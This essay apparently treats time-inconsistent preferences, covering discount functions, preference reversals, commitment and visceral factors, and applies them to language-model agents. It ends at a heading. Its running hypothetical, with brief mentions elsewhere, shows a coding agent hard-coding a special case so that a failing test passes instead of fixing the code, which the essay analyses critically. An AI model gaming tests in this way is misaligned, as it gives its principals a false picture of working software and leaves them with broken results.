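# Time-inconsistent preferences and short-sighted choices in AI agents

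## What a time-inconsistent choice is, and how a language-model agent chooses

A decision-maker is time-inconsistent if their ranking of outcomes at given dates changes only because time has passed. For example, a saver plans in January to put aside the June bonus, then spends it in June despite having learned nothing new. Economists and psychologists have studied such changes in people and animals for decades. The same question now arises for AI agents, programs in which a language model works towards a goal through a long series of actions. The goal may be weeks away, with smaller gains available at every step.

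Suppose a company gives a coding agent thirty days to build a billing service, and will judge the service by how reliably it runs at the end. On day three a test fails because the code mishandles dates. The agent can either write a special case for the one date in the test, which makes the test pass that afternoon, or rebuild the date handling, which takes longer but keeps the invoices correct in week four. Say the patch is worth ten points of progress on day three, the rebuild is worth fifteen points on day thirty, and the agent chooses the patch.

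Researchers would call the patch the smaller-sooner option (less reward, early) and the rebuild the larger-later option (more reward, after a delay). Taking a smaller, earlier gain over a larger, later one is a myopic choice, whatever the cause. The cause is hard to identify because at least four different things could lead an agent to choose the patch.

### Four explanations of one shortcut

The agent may simply discount steeply. To discount a reward is to give it less weight because it comes later, and a discount function is the rule that fixes what fraction of its value the reward keeps after a given delay. If each day of delay takes off 5 per cent, fifteen points that lie 27 days away count for fewer than four today, and ten points now win easily. There is no slip in the reasoning here. The agent has the consequences right and gives the distant one little weight. (The company asked for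 a good result on day thirty and never asked for any discounting, so it still has grounds to complain.)

A second possibility is a preference reversal. On day one the agent ranked the rebuild above the patch and planned accordingly. By day three the patch's payoff was close, and the agent ranked the patch higher, though nothing else had changed. To establish this, an observer needs the agent's rankings from two different times, and a single shortcut shows only one.

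Something in the agent's context, the text the model has before it when it produces its next output, may instead have shifted the choice. Suppose the test software prints BUILD FAILING in capitals after every command. The agent already has that fact, so the repeated line adds no information, but it makes the failure more salient, meaning more likely to draw attention regardless of its value. If the line were deleted, the same agent would do the rebuild. This effect need not involve timing, since a salient line could also tip a choice between two options whose benefits both arrive this afternoon.

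The last explanation is a planning failure. The agent gives day thirty its full weight but never works out that a special case for one date will produce wrong invoices on others, or it works this out in its notes and then doesn't use it. A fairly direct check is to state the consequence plainly in the context. An agent that had only failed to look ahead should then choose the rebuild, while one that discounts the future steeply would still choose the patch.

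These explanations can combine, and in real cases it is seldom clear which ones apply. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The library's human developer had defined the replacement names once, for the whole module. The agent rewrote only the lines inside the one function the task exercised. On a later task, the same agent succeeded when it started from the developer's version and failed when it started from its own. This looks much like the billing patch, but nobody had offered the agent a choice between rewards at different times, so we can't infer a discount rate or a preference reversal from it.

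An agent may also make a choice that causes trouble later because it had no means of knowing what was coming, and this possibility has to be ruled out before any of the four explanations can apply. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build a code-search tool in five stages. The first stage covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its first version to Python faces a cascade of rewrites later. At the first stage, however, it has only the first specification, which doesn't mention the other languages, though a good engineer might have guessed that more would follow. In the billing case, by contrast, the company had stated the month-long goal at the start.

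### Impatience and inconsistency

The first two explanations are separate, though people often run them together. Strotz (1955) posed the original problem in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asking whether someone who makes the best plan as things look today will follow it later, when they are free to reconsider and all their expectations about future desires and means have come true. Strotz answered that they generally will not if the weight they give a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. The exception is discounting at a constant rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same whether the person judges it in 1956 or in 1957, so the later judgement confirms the earlier plan.

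Preferences are time-consistent if the ranking of dated outcomes stays the same as time passes, unless new information arrives. The psychiatrist George Ainslie includes the same exception when he describes what standard utility theory assumes about people. For example, if a customer announces on day two that she will inspect the test results on day three, the patch becomes more valuable, and an agent that changes its plan for that reason is not being inconsistent.

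On day one, the agent that discounts value by 5 per cent per day values the patch, which is two days off, at 9.0 points and the rebuild, which is 29 days off, at 3.4. On day three it values them at 10 and 3.8. Both values have grown in the same proportion, so their order cannot change. The agent is very impatient but consistent, and a request for a detailed plan on day one would have revealed that it intended to choose the patch.

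Now take a second agent, which discounts at 1 per cent a day when it makes its plan on day one and at 2 per cent a day when day three arrives. On day one it values the rebuild at 11.2 points and the patch at 9.8, so it plans to rebuild. On day three it values the patch at 10 and the rebuild at 8.7, so it patches. Unlike the first agent, it abandons its plan, even though it is more patient on both days. The example follows a counterexample in a footnote to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), which shows that a person who applies a single discount rate to all future delays can still be inconsistent if that rate changes from one date to the next. A discount function that never changes can also produce reversals if it falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. An agent that planned to patch but then does the rebuild is also inconsistent,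 even though the company welcomes the change.

Stationarity is a different property from time consistency, although the two sound alike. Preferences are stationary if, when asked at a single moment, a person ranks two dated rewards the same way after both are delayed equally. Someone who would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would also wait for $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, violates stationarity. One might predict from these answers that the person will take the $100 when day 30 comes, but that prediction could be wrong.

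Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed that answers from one sitting predict whether someone is time consistent only if their preferences are also time invariant, meaning that they depend on how far away the rewards are and not on the calendar date of the question. Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Halevy tested economics students for both stationarity and time consistency, with a second round of questions four or five weeks after the first. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of these gave stationary answers, and about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. Questions from one sitting would therefore have misclassified many of the students.

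### How a language-model agent produces a choice

A language model is a large neural network that takes in a sequence of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program builds an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the network again. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, first using a large amount of text and then usually using examples and feedback that make the model more likely to follow instructions and complete tasks. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so any difference between answers must come from the context or from chance.

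A working agent's context typically contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output, and any files or error messages returned so far. Its length is limited, so on a long job the surrounding software may summarize or drop older material.

That surrounding software turns a model into an agent. It passes the context to the model, and the model produces an action as text, such as a command to run the tests. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context as a new observation. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. Designs vary. Of the five coding systems that Pan and colleagues compared, one is little more than this loop, while another follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a patch and checking it.

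On day three, an agent has its plan from day one only if the plan is still in its context or in a file that it opens. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, every task begins in a fresh session and only the code carries over. Orlanski and colleagues also withhold the earlier conversation. If an agent departs from an earlier intention under these conditions, the most likely reason is that the model had no record of it. Counting this as a preference reversal would be a mistake, even though a human observer would see a broken resolution.

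Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. This text joins the context and affects what follows, so the model can use it to work through what a patch will do in week four. The reasoning may not fully describe how the model reached its answer, and it isn't guaranteed to make the model less short-sighted. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that chain of thought strengthened present bias, the extra value placed on immediate rewards, in a model with 4 billion weights but made one with 8 billion weights more patient.

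A persona prompt is an instruction to answer in a role, such as a cautious bank engineer or a founder with a demonstration tomorrow. A model may well choose differently in these two roles, even though its weights are the same. Any measurement of patience therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

An agent's choices also depend on chance. The program usually draws the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Even at the lowest setting, small numerical differences between runs can change an answer. In an agent loop, one early difference leads to different commands, results and, some hours later, code. Pan and colleagues observed this effect directly by running the first task of each sequence twice from identical code. Across all systems, the success rates of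 the two runs differed by 1.8 percentage points, but for one combination of agent and model they were 43 and 50 per cent.

This noise can look like inconsistency. If an agent chooses the patch in 30 per cent of runs on both day one and day three, and we run it once on each day, there is a 21 per cent chance that it picks the rebuild first and the patch second, and so appears to reverse. Only the frequencies over many runs can show whether the agent's preference has changed.

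### What "preference" means for a model

For a language model, a preference is a stable pattern of choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses the word similarly, for stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, and reports them across 20 models. In its three experiments, the models had to carry out the tasks they picked, which is stronger evidence than if they had only ranked them. But the models chose between kinds of task, so the experiments don't show how they weigh sooner rewards against later ones. The definition also doesn't require a model to have feelings, since a model may reliably pick a larger, later reward whether or not it is conscious.

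A language model's choices don't always meet the stability condition. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a small model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. The model picked the ten-year option about half the time, choosing by the options' position in the list. Someone counting only the ten-year answers might have called this patience. When the question had no deadline, the same model kept the same preference when the options were reordered, so a model's choices can be stable on one kind of question and not on another.

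An agent's choices can also differ from what it says it prefers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to a general question, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. If the billing agent says, in answer to a general question, that reliability always comes before speed, its patch on day three is still separate evidence of what it prefers.

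Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which is caring less about a later consequence for any reason, including uncertainty, from time preference in the strict sense, which is preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Only time discounting transfers easily to a model, because time preference refers to well-being at particular times. Halevy's students chose between real payments and lived through the weeks before the second round. A model that picks $100 today usually receives no money, and it experiences no wait for the $110. Its reward is whatever the question or task counts as a gain.

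A language model does not experience waiting, even during a project that runs for thirty real days. The network computes only when the software calls it, and the idle hours in between leave no trace except perhaps a timestamp. Unlike a person, the model can register that a reward is getting closer only through a change in text, such as a new date, a longer log or a line about the time remaining. An experimenter who wants to find a preference reversal therefore has to change the dates and leave every other word as it was.

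## How discount functions produce preference reversals

The shape of the discount function determines whether a change of dates alone can reverse a preference. Most of the research uses three functions. In each, A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is what the reward is worth to the chooser now.

### The three functions

The exponential function is V = A × δ^D, where δ (delta) is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps over one unit of delay. If δ is 0.95 a day, every extra day removes 5 per cent of the remaining value. The economist Paul Samuelson set out the original model in 1937, and economists adopted it as their standard account of choice over time. Ainslie objects, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), that the model does not account for a regular tendency to form temporary preferences. Engineers usually discount exponentially too when they train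 agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

The hyperbolic function is V = A / (1 + kD), where the discount rate k sets how steeply value falls. With k at 0.1 a day, a reward loses half its value over the first 10 days but takes another 20 days to lose half of what is left. The first day of delay reduces the reward's remaining value by 9 per cent, and the thirty-first reduces it by only 2.4 per cent. The proportional rate of decline is k / (1 + kD), which shrinks as the delay grows.

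The quasi-hyperbolic function reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same extra factor, β (beta). An immediate reward keeps its full value, so V = A, while a reward delayed by D whole periods is worth V = A × β × δ^D. A β below 1 is present bias in its simplest form, and if β equals 1, the function is exponential again. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took this formula from a model of how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones and used it to describe conflict within one person. The formula reproduces the main feature of the hyperbola, a high discount rate over short delays and a low one over long delays, and is much easier to work with.

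Strictly, these functions apply to the benefit a person enjoys on a given date. Money is an imperfect substitute for that benefit because people can save it or borrow against it. A massage can't be saved. In a 2010 lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson asked the audience to choose between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour, and then between the same two massages a week later. The example below uses dollars for simplicity and treats each dollar as one unit of value.

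### One choice under each function

An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 per day can choose $60 now or $100 in 10 days. The $60 has no delay, so it is worth $60. The $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 10) = $50, so the agent takes the $60.

A front-end delay postpones both rewards by the same amount, here 30 days. The $60 is then worth 60 / (1 + 0.1 × 30) = 15 and the $100 is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 40) = 20. The agent now prefers the $100, although the amounts and the 10-day gap have not changed.

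If the agent keeps the same discount function as the days pass, it will first plan to wait for the $100 and later change its mind. The two rewards have equal value when the $60 is 5 days away, since 60 / 1.5 and 100 / 2.5 are both 40. After that, the agent prefers the $60.

With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.99 a day, a quasi-hyperbolic agent makes the same two choices. It values an immediate $60 at 60 and $100 in 10 days at 100 × 0.5 × 0.99^10, or about 45. With 30 days added to both delays, the values are about 22 and 33. But this agent switches much later, only when the $60 becomes available immediately. One day before that, it still values the $60 at 29.7 and the $100 at 44.8.

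An exponential agent never switches its preference, however patient it is. The table includes one patient and one impatient exponential agent, and gives first the value of the $60, then the value of the $100.

| Days until the $60 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | Exponential, δ = 0.99 | Exponential, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.0 and 20.0 | 22.2 and 33.4 | 44.4 and 66.9 | 2.5 and 1.5 |
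| 5 | 40.0 and 40.0 | 28.5 and 43.0 | 57.1 and 86.0 | 35.4 and 20.6 |
| 1 | 54.5 and 47.6 | 29.7 and 44.8 | 59.4 and 89.5 | 54.0 and 31.4 |
| 0 | 60.0 and 50.0 | 60.0 and 45.2 | 60.0 and 90.4 | 60.0 and 34.9 |

With a front-end delay of one day, the quasi-hyperbolic agent would already switch to the $100, while the hyperbolic agent would still prefer the $60. An experimenter who tested only that delay would miss the hyperbolic agent's reversal.

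### Why only a constant rate keeps the ranking fixed

Moving two rewards back by the same number of days doesn't change which one the agent prefers if both lose the same proportion of their value. A reward delayed by D keeps a fraction f(D) of its value. If the smaller reward arrives after a delay of D and the larger one arrives L later, the agent waits for the larger one when the smaller amount divided by the larger is less than f(D + L) / f(D).

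For the exponential function, this fraction is δ^(D + L) / δ^D = δ^L. The front-end delay D cancels, so it doesn't affect the choice. For the hyperbolic agent above, the fraction is 0.5 when the smaller reward is immediate and 0.8 when it is 30 days away. The agent's preference reverses because $60 is 0.6 of $100, which lies between these two values. If the smaller reward were $45, the agent would wait for the $100 at any distance. If it were $85, the agent would plan to wait only while the $85 was more than about 47 days away.

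The same reasoning shows that only a constant discount rate rules out reversals for every pair of amounts. If f(D + L) / f(D) differs between two front-end delays, there is always a pair of amounts whose ratio lies between the two values, and the agent will reverse its preference on that pair. Strotz proved the result for whole plans of spending over time.

Strotz distinguished between weighting a pleasure by how far away it is and weighting it by its calendar date. A man may put extra weight on champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason applies equally in March and in August. Extra weight on particular dates therefore does not cause preferences to reverse.

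### The first demonstrations

The first evidence of preference reversals was indirect and came from pigeons. In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave birds a little food immediately if they pecked a key and more food after a delay if they didn't. Most of them pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then offered a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the immediate option from becoming available. Three of the ten birds pecked this early key consistently, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. They did not peck it when it had no such effect, which suggests that they pecked it because it removed the immediate option.

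Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, varied how far in advance pigeons made this kind of decision. The birds invariably chose 2 seconds of immediate access to grain over 4 seconds of access after a 4-second wait. An earlier choice determined whether, T seconds later, they would get that same pair of options or only the larger, delayed reward. The birds kept both options open when T was short but committed to the larger reward when T was long.

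Both experiments implied that the birds' preference changed as the food came closer, but neither measured the change directly. Ainslie and Herrnstein measured it in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (1981), using six pigeons over 320 sessions and 11 months. One key gave 2 seconds of grain after a delay of D seconds, and the other gave 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds. When D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. As D increased to 12 seconds, all six switched to the larger reward on most or all trials, and each bird's preference reversed before D reached 8 seconds.

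When the experimenters lowered D again, four birds returned to the smaller reward and two stayed with the larger. One of these two had met the delays in rising order and the other in falling order, so the order of the conditions does not explain why they stayed. Months of practice may have taught them to wait. The experiment also gave each bird only one choice per trial, so it could not reconsider as the food approached. The commitment experiments do show a bird acting at one moment against what it would do a few seconds later.

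A reversal rules out a constant discount rate, but it doesn't show that discounting is hyperbolic. If 4 seconds of grain is worth exactly twice as much as 2 seconds, preference under the function A / (1 + kD) switches at a front-end delay of less than 4 seconds for any k. Ainslie and Herrnstein's range of up to 8 seconds is too wide to test this prediction.

The best-known early figures on how people discount future rewards come from the economist Richard Thaler in 1981. *Exponential discounting anomalies* describes how Thaler named a prize that subjects could have today and asked how large a later prize would have to be to make waiting just as attractive. To give up $15 now, subjects typically wanted $30 after three months, $60 after a year or $100 after three years. These amounts correspond to annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent.

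The falling rates fit a hyperbolic shape better than a constant rate, though no single hyperbola matches all three answers. The first answer implies a k of 4 a year, the second 3 and the third about 1.9. The quasi-hyperbolic function fits the longest delay less well than the hyperbolic one. With β and δ set to match the first two answers, it predicts that people would want about $380 to wait three years, nearly four times what they asked for. Thaler's subjects priced only delays that began immediately, and nobody observed them changing their minds.

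Ainslie and Varda Haendel looked for preference reversals in people in 1983. A substantial number of their subjects preferred $50 immediately to $100 in six months, but did not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. Ainslie reports in his *Annotated Bibliography* that the pattern appeared in subjects with and without a substance abuse disorder, and with real and imaginary money. These answers bear on stationarity, which Halevy found does not determine what the same people will choose when the earlier payment comes due.

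### Naive and sophisticated agents

A discount function determines how an agent ranks its options at each moment, but not whether the agent knows that the ranking will change. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates this with two simulated agents, Alice and Beth, who walk across a small grid to find lunch. Both discount hyperbolically, and from the starting point both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop.

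Alice is naive, meaning she expects her future self to value the options as she does now. She takes the shortest route to the café, which runs past the donut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she comes to prefer a donut and goes in. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her later choices correctly. She foresees that she would stop for a donut on Alice's route, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

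The earlier numbers show how long a detour Beth would take to avoid the donut shop. The donut is worth 60 and is 30 steps away, the café is worth 100 and is 10 steps beyond it, and k is 0.1 per step. At the start, the café's discounted value is 20 and the donut's is 15, but on the direct route she would never reach the café. A detour of 10 extra steps lowers the café's value to 16.7, still above the donut's 15. She would accept a detour of up to 16 extra steps, provided that it kept her well away from the shop.

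Each agent in Evans and colleagues' formal model plans by simulating its own future choices, and the two agents differ in one term, the delay used in that simulation. Alice's simulation keeps counting delays from the moment of planning, so a donut that she will reach in 30 steps still counts as 30 steps away when her simulated future self reaches it. Beth's simulation resets the delay to zero at each future step, as her actual future self will.

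Foresight doesn't always make an agent more patient. The donut chain has a second branch slightly closer to the start. If the detour were closed and Beth expected to give in on the way to the café, she would go straight to the nearer branch, whereas Alice, who expects to hold out, would set off for the café. If the café were attractive enough, Beth could correctly predict that she would walk past the donut shop on the way there.

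The example also shows how hard it is to infer preferences from behaviour. Evans and colleagues built a program that infers an agent's tastes and biases from its path, and gave it three trips in which the agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts. Beth's detour could also be explained without time inconsistency, because she might have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed.

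### Commitment

Beth's detour is a form of commitment, an action taken now that removes or penalizes a later option. Strotz called this precommitment and used himself as an example. He had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Someone who cannot commit can instead use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means dropping any plan they know they won't carry out and choosing the best of the rest.

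Strotz asked why people do not commit themselves more often, and his answer was uncertainty. A person who does not know what they will want or be able to do next year has a reason to keep their options open, and may even pay to do so.

Laibson's paper shows how ordinary savings can serve as a commitment device. In his model, a consumer can hold money in a form she can spend immediately or in one she must decide to sell a full period before the cash arrives. The second form protects her savings because deciding to sell brings her nothing today. Selling and keeping both bring benefits only in the future, so β reduces both equally and drops out of the comparison. Laibson classified more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion that American households held in domestic assets at the end of 1994 as hard to sell quickly, including pensions and homes. He acknowledged that people also hold such assets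 for other reasons, such as high returns, so the total doesn't measure demand for commitment. His model also predicts that easier borrowing can leave people worse off by removing the obstacles that protected their savings.

In *Restricting Temptations* (2013), people chose larger, later rewards more often when they could commit in advance than when they had to rely on willpower, with the same rewards and delays in both tasks. Those who gave in most often when relying on willpower were the most likely to benefit from commitment. Commitment also had a clear advantage over a plain choice between the two rewards in the first study, but this advantage was not statistically significant in the smaller second study.

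A commitment can also be partial. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose in advance to have the smaller reward followed by a period of darkness as punishment. They did this more often when the choice between rewards was further away. They could still take the smaller reward, and occasionally they did.

One explanation of this behaviour doesn't need a hyperbolic function. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, argue that the best account of commitment is a decision system made of several parts with different discount rates. A simple average shows how this could work. Suppose one part discounts exponentially with δ at 0.8 and another with δ at 0.99, and the agent acts on the mean of their valuations. It values $100 in 10 days at about $51, so it takes $60 now instead. With 30 days added to both delays, it values the $60 at about $22 and the $100 at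 about $33, so it prefers to wait, even though each part's own preferences are consistent over time.

### Whether inconsistency is irrational

The usual argument that inconsistent preferences are irrational is that other people can exploit them. Suppose the hyperbolic agent from the worked example has a claim to $60 on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to exchange it for a claim to $100 on day 40, for a fee of $1. The agent values the two claims at $15 and $20, so it accepts. On day 30, the trader offers $60 in cash for the $100 claim, again for a fee of $1. The agent now values the claim at only $50 and would net $59 from the trade, so it accepts again. After both fees it has $58, when it would have had $60 without trading.

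Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump. This one doesn't work on an exponential agent, which would never make both exchanges. The impatient agent in the table would refuse the first, and the patient one would refuse the second. A hyperbolic agent's loss is limited, however, because it reverses its preference only once on a given pair of rewards. The trader could keep profiting only with new pairs and an agent that never learned from earlier trades.

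The pump also requires the agent to be naive. A sophisticated agent would know on day 0 that it would trade back on day 30, so it would not pay for an exchange it expected to undo. It could still lose money by paying up to $5 on day 0 for a version of the $100 claim that it could not sell, a restriction that an agent with consistent preferences would not need. Whether this counts as exploitation is debatable, since the sophisticated agent gets what it pays for.

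Strotz made a similar distinction. He saw nothing obviously irrational in a person's best plan changing over time, and thought it would be irrational to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was best yesterday. But he thought a rational person must take the future conflict between their preferences into account. On this view, Alice makes a mistake and Beth does not, although their preferences are equally inconsistent.

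A more radical reply is that the person on day 0 and the person on day 30 are like two different people with different tastes. Strotz compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. On this view, each trade with the money pump was good by the standards of whoever made it, and there is no reason to call the day-0 ranking correct and the day-30 ranking a lapse.

A defender of consistency can reasonably reply that keeping the $60 and paying nobody is better than the final result by both the day-0 and day-30 rankings, so the complaint doesn't depend on favoring either ranking. But two separate people can also end up with a result they both dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma, without either having reasoned badly. The money pump shows that inconsistent preferences can lose an agent money, but it does not by itself show that the preferences are mistaken.

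*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) goes further and argues that a properly forward-looking person must be time-inconsistent. Such a person cares about their overall well-being in every future period, not only about the pleasures of each moment. Suppose that my well-being today is today's pleasure, plus 0.495 of tomorrow's well-being, plus 0.245 (0.495 squared) of the next day's, and so on. Tomorrow's pleasure then counts for 0.495. A pleasure two days away counts for 0.245 directly and another 0.245 because I will be looking forward to it tomorrow, or 0.49 in total. The first day of delay cuts a pleasure's weight by about half, and the second by only 1 per cent. These are the weights of a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β at 0.5 and δ at 0.99, and they follow from caring about my overall well-being on each future day.

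A hyperbolic curve can also arise without any change of taste, for example from reasonable doubt about whether a promised reward will arrive. So a reversal on its own is weak evidence of irrationality. Strotz still had a practical preference between the selves. He would trust a person to divide resources between two distant years, but worried about decisions that bring immediate satisfaction and leave the person worse off later.

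The defence that each self is entitled to its own ranking matters less when an agent acts for someone else, as in the billing example, because the company bears the consequences of the reversal.

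## How a vivid near reward can outweigh a distant goal

A discount function depends only on a reward's size and delay. People's choices also seem to depend on whether they can see, smell or picture the reward. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates compares the pull of near pleasures to an optical illusion. He argues that pleasures, like objects, look bigger from close by, so a person who gives up a large distant good for a small near one has measured badly. He recommends an art of measurement that would show each pleasure at its true size. On this view, nobody knowingly takes the worse option.

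Many modern writers on temptation reject that conclusion because smokers and dieters often say they knew at the time that they were making a mistake. These writers disagree about what causes the choice when a person has correctly judged the sizes of the rewards.

### Competing interests

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie argues that hyperbolic discounting explains many experiences for which other writers had assumed special mechanisms. How a preference reversal feels depends on how long the new preference lasts before the old ranking returns. A very brief preference may not register as a preference, and Ainslie uses preferences lasting fractions of a second to explain behaviour that seems involuntary. A very long one can seem wholehearted, and he places addictions in between, at hours or days.

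In Ainslie's account, a person contains competing interests, each formed around getting a particular reward. The interest in a good night's sleep is stronger in the afternoon than at midnight, so the person has to commit in the afternoon, perhaps by leaving their novel at the office so they can't stay up reading it. *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a summary of his book, quotes his phrase for this conflict, "limited warfare among successive selves".

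An agent can also resist a near reward by treating today's choice as a precedent for later ones. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 per day values $60 now at 60 and $100 in 10 days at 50. Suppose it will face this choice four times, 30 days apart, and believes that whatever it does today it will do every time. Taking the $60 each time is now worth about 89.6, and waiting each time about 91.6. The agent waits because it gains more from waiting in the three later choices than the 10 points it gives up today. This reasoning fails if the agent can treat today as an exception, which is why Ainslie thinks resolutions work best when they draw a clear line.

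Nothing here requires the reward to be visible. Only its date matters.

### Visceral factors

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, thought that the timing of rewards alone left too much unexplained. People are far more impulsive about food, sex and drugs than about most other goods, and a discount curve doesn't explain why. Timing also can't explain why cookie shops vent baking smells into shopping malls, since the smell doesn't make the cookie available any sooner.

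His own explanation relies on visceral factors such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, craving and strong emotion. Each feels good or (usually) bad in itself, and each changes how much a person wants particular things. Deprivation can trigger one, and so can the sight, smell or physical closeness of the reward. A small taste may be the strongest cue, but almost anything that has accompanied the reward can have this effect, even the colour of a room.

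A visceral factor such as hunger narrows attention to the present and to whatever would relieve it. Loewenstein expects a hungry person to be short-sighted when choosing between food now and food later. The same person would probably choose as usual between food tomorrow and food the day after, and between money now and money later if the money couldn't buy food. A single discount function applied to every good could not produce this pattern.

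Loewenstein writes the value of a good as v(x, a, t), where x is the amount, a is the level of the visceral factor, such as hunger, when the person consumes it, and t is the delay. Suppose a mildly hungry woman is indifferent between a small meal now and a large one in four hours. Now suppose instead that she is very hungry and will be equally hungry in four hours. If hunger raised the value of both meals in the same proportion, she would still be indifferent. Loewenstein predicts that she will take the small meal, because the hunger she feels now influences her more than the hunger she expects.

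The influence of hunger or a craving ends when the feeling subsides, and people then forget how strong it was. They therefore underestimate it the next time, as when a former addict believes a small dose will be safe. In his view, high-pressure salespeople insist on a signature today because the influence is temporary.

Loewenstein's most direct evidence on timing is a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski, who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most said they would rather avoid it, but most of the women reversed their decision after labour began. Women who had given birth before also reversed, so ignorance of the pain can't be the whole explanation. Loewenstein argues that hyperbolic discounting should have made at least some women change their minds as labour approached, and none did. This is a reasonable objection to a smooth hyperbola, but the quasi-hyperbolic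 function gives extra weight only to what is immediate, so it also predicts no switch until the pain starts. Childbirth alone can't separate present bias from a visceral factor, because the pain starts just as the choice becomes immediate. Loewenstein called his claims "propositions" to mark them as tentative.

### The waiting experiments

Experiments on children better separate a reward's vividness from its nearness, because an experimenter can hide a treat without changing when the child may eat it. The psychologist Walter Mischel ran the best-known ones at a nursery school at Stanford University. A child sat alone in a room, knowing the experimenter would eventually return with the better of two treats. The child could end the wait at any time with a signal, usually a bell, but would then get only the lesser treat.

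In 1970, Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen varied which treats the 32 children in their study could see. Over the next six years, Mischel and several colleagues varied what children thought about as they waited. The table gives average waiting times, rounded to the minute. The studies had different time limits, so times are comparable only within each study.

| Study | What the child saw or thought about | Average wait |
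|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Neither treat in view | 11 minutes |
| 1970 | Only the lesser treat in view | 6 minutes |
| 1970 | Only the better treat in view | 5 minutes |
| 1970 | Both treats in view | 1 minute |
| 1972 | Treats out of sight, child thinks of something fun | 14 minutes |
| 1972 | Treats out of sight, child thinks about the treats | Under 1 minute |
| 1975 | Child thinks of how the treats taste | 6 minutes |
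| 1975 | Child thinks of marshmallows as clouds, or pretzels as logs | 14 minutes |
| 1976 | Real treats, which the child imagines as a picture | 18 minutes |
| 1976 | A picture of the treats, which the child imagines as real | 6 minutes |

Children waited less time for the better treat when they could see it, even if the lesser one was hidden. Vividness therefore does not simply add value to whichever reward a child can see, since that would have made them wait longer. Loewenstein explains that seeing either treat makes a child hungrier, and a hungry child wants food now. A photograph lengthened the wait, apparently because it reminded children of what they were waiting for without making them hungry.

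Janet Metcalfe and Mischel built a general theory on these findings in *A hot/cool-system analysis of delay of gratification* (1999). They propose a cool "know" system, which is slow, strategic and emotionally neutral, and a hot "go" system, which is impulsive and responds reflexively to whatever stimulus is present. Seeing a marshmallow or thinking about its taste activates the hot system. Covering the marshmallow or thinking of it as a cloud returns control to the cool system, even partway through a wait. The theory fits the waiting times well, but Metcalfe and Mischel already knew those results when they designed it.

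The experiments have weaknesses. The 1970 study had only eight children in each condition. The amounts were fixed, but nobody told the children how long they would have to wait, so each child had to guess. Random assignment makes it unlikely that children in one condition started out expecting a longer wait than the others, though a child's guess could still change during the wait.

The tests became famous for a different claim, that a preschooler's waiting time predicts success in later life. In 1990, Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that waiting time had correlations of 0.42 and 0.57 with verbal and mathematical scores on a college admission test, based on about 35 of the children. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan tried to replicate this in 2018 with more than 900 children, concentrating on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree. In that group, the association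 with achievement at age 15 was about half as large as in the original, and it fell by another two-thirds once they controlled for family background, early ability and the home environment. In a 2024 follow-up of the same sample to age 26, waiting time did not reliably predict adult outcomes. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found a similar result in 2020 when they traced 113 of the Stanford children into middle age.

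These follow-ups weaken the idea that waiting time measures a lasting trait. They don't bear on the effect of hiding the treats, which is a difference between conditions rather than between kinds of children. If anything, waiting time was never likely to reveal much about a child's next twenty years, since it can drop from 11 minutes to 1 when the treats are uncovered.

### Distance and abstraction

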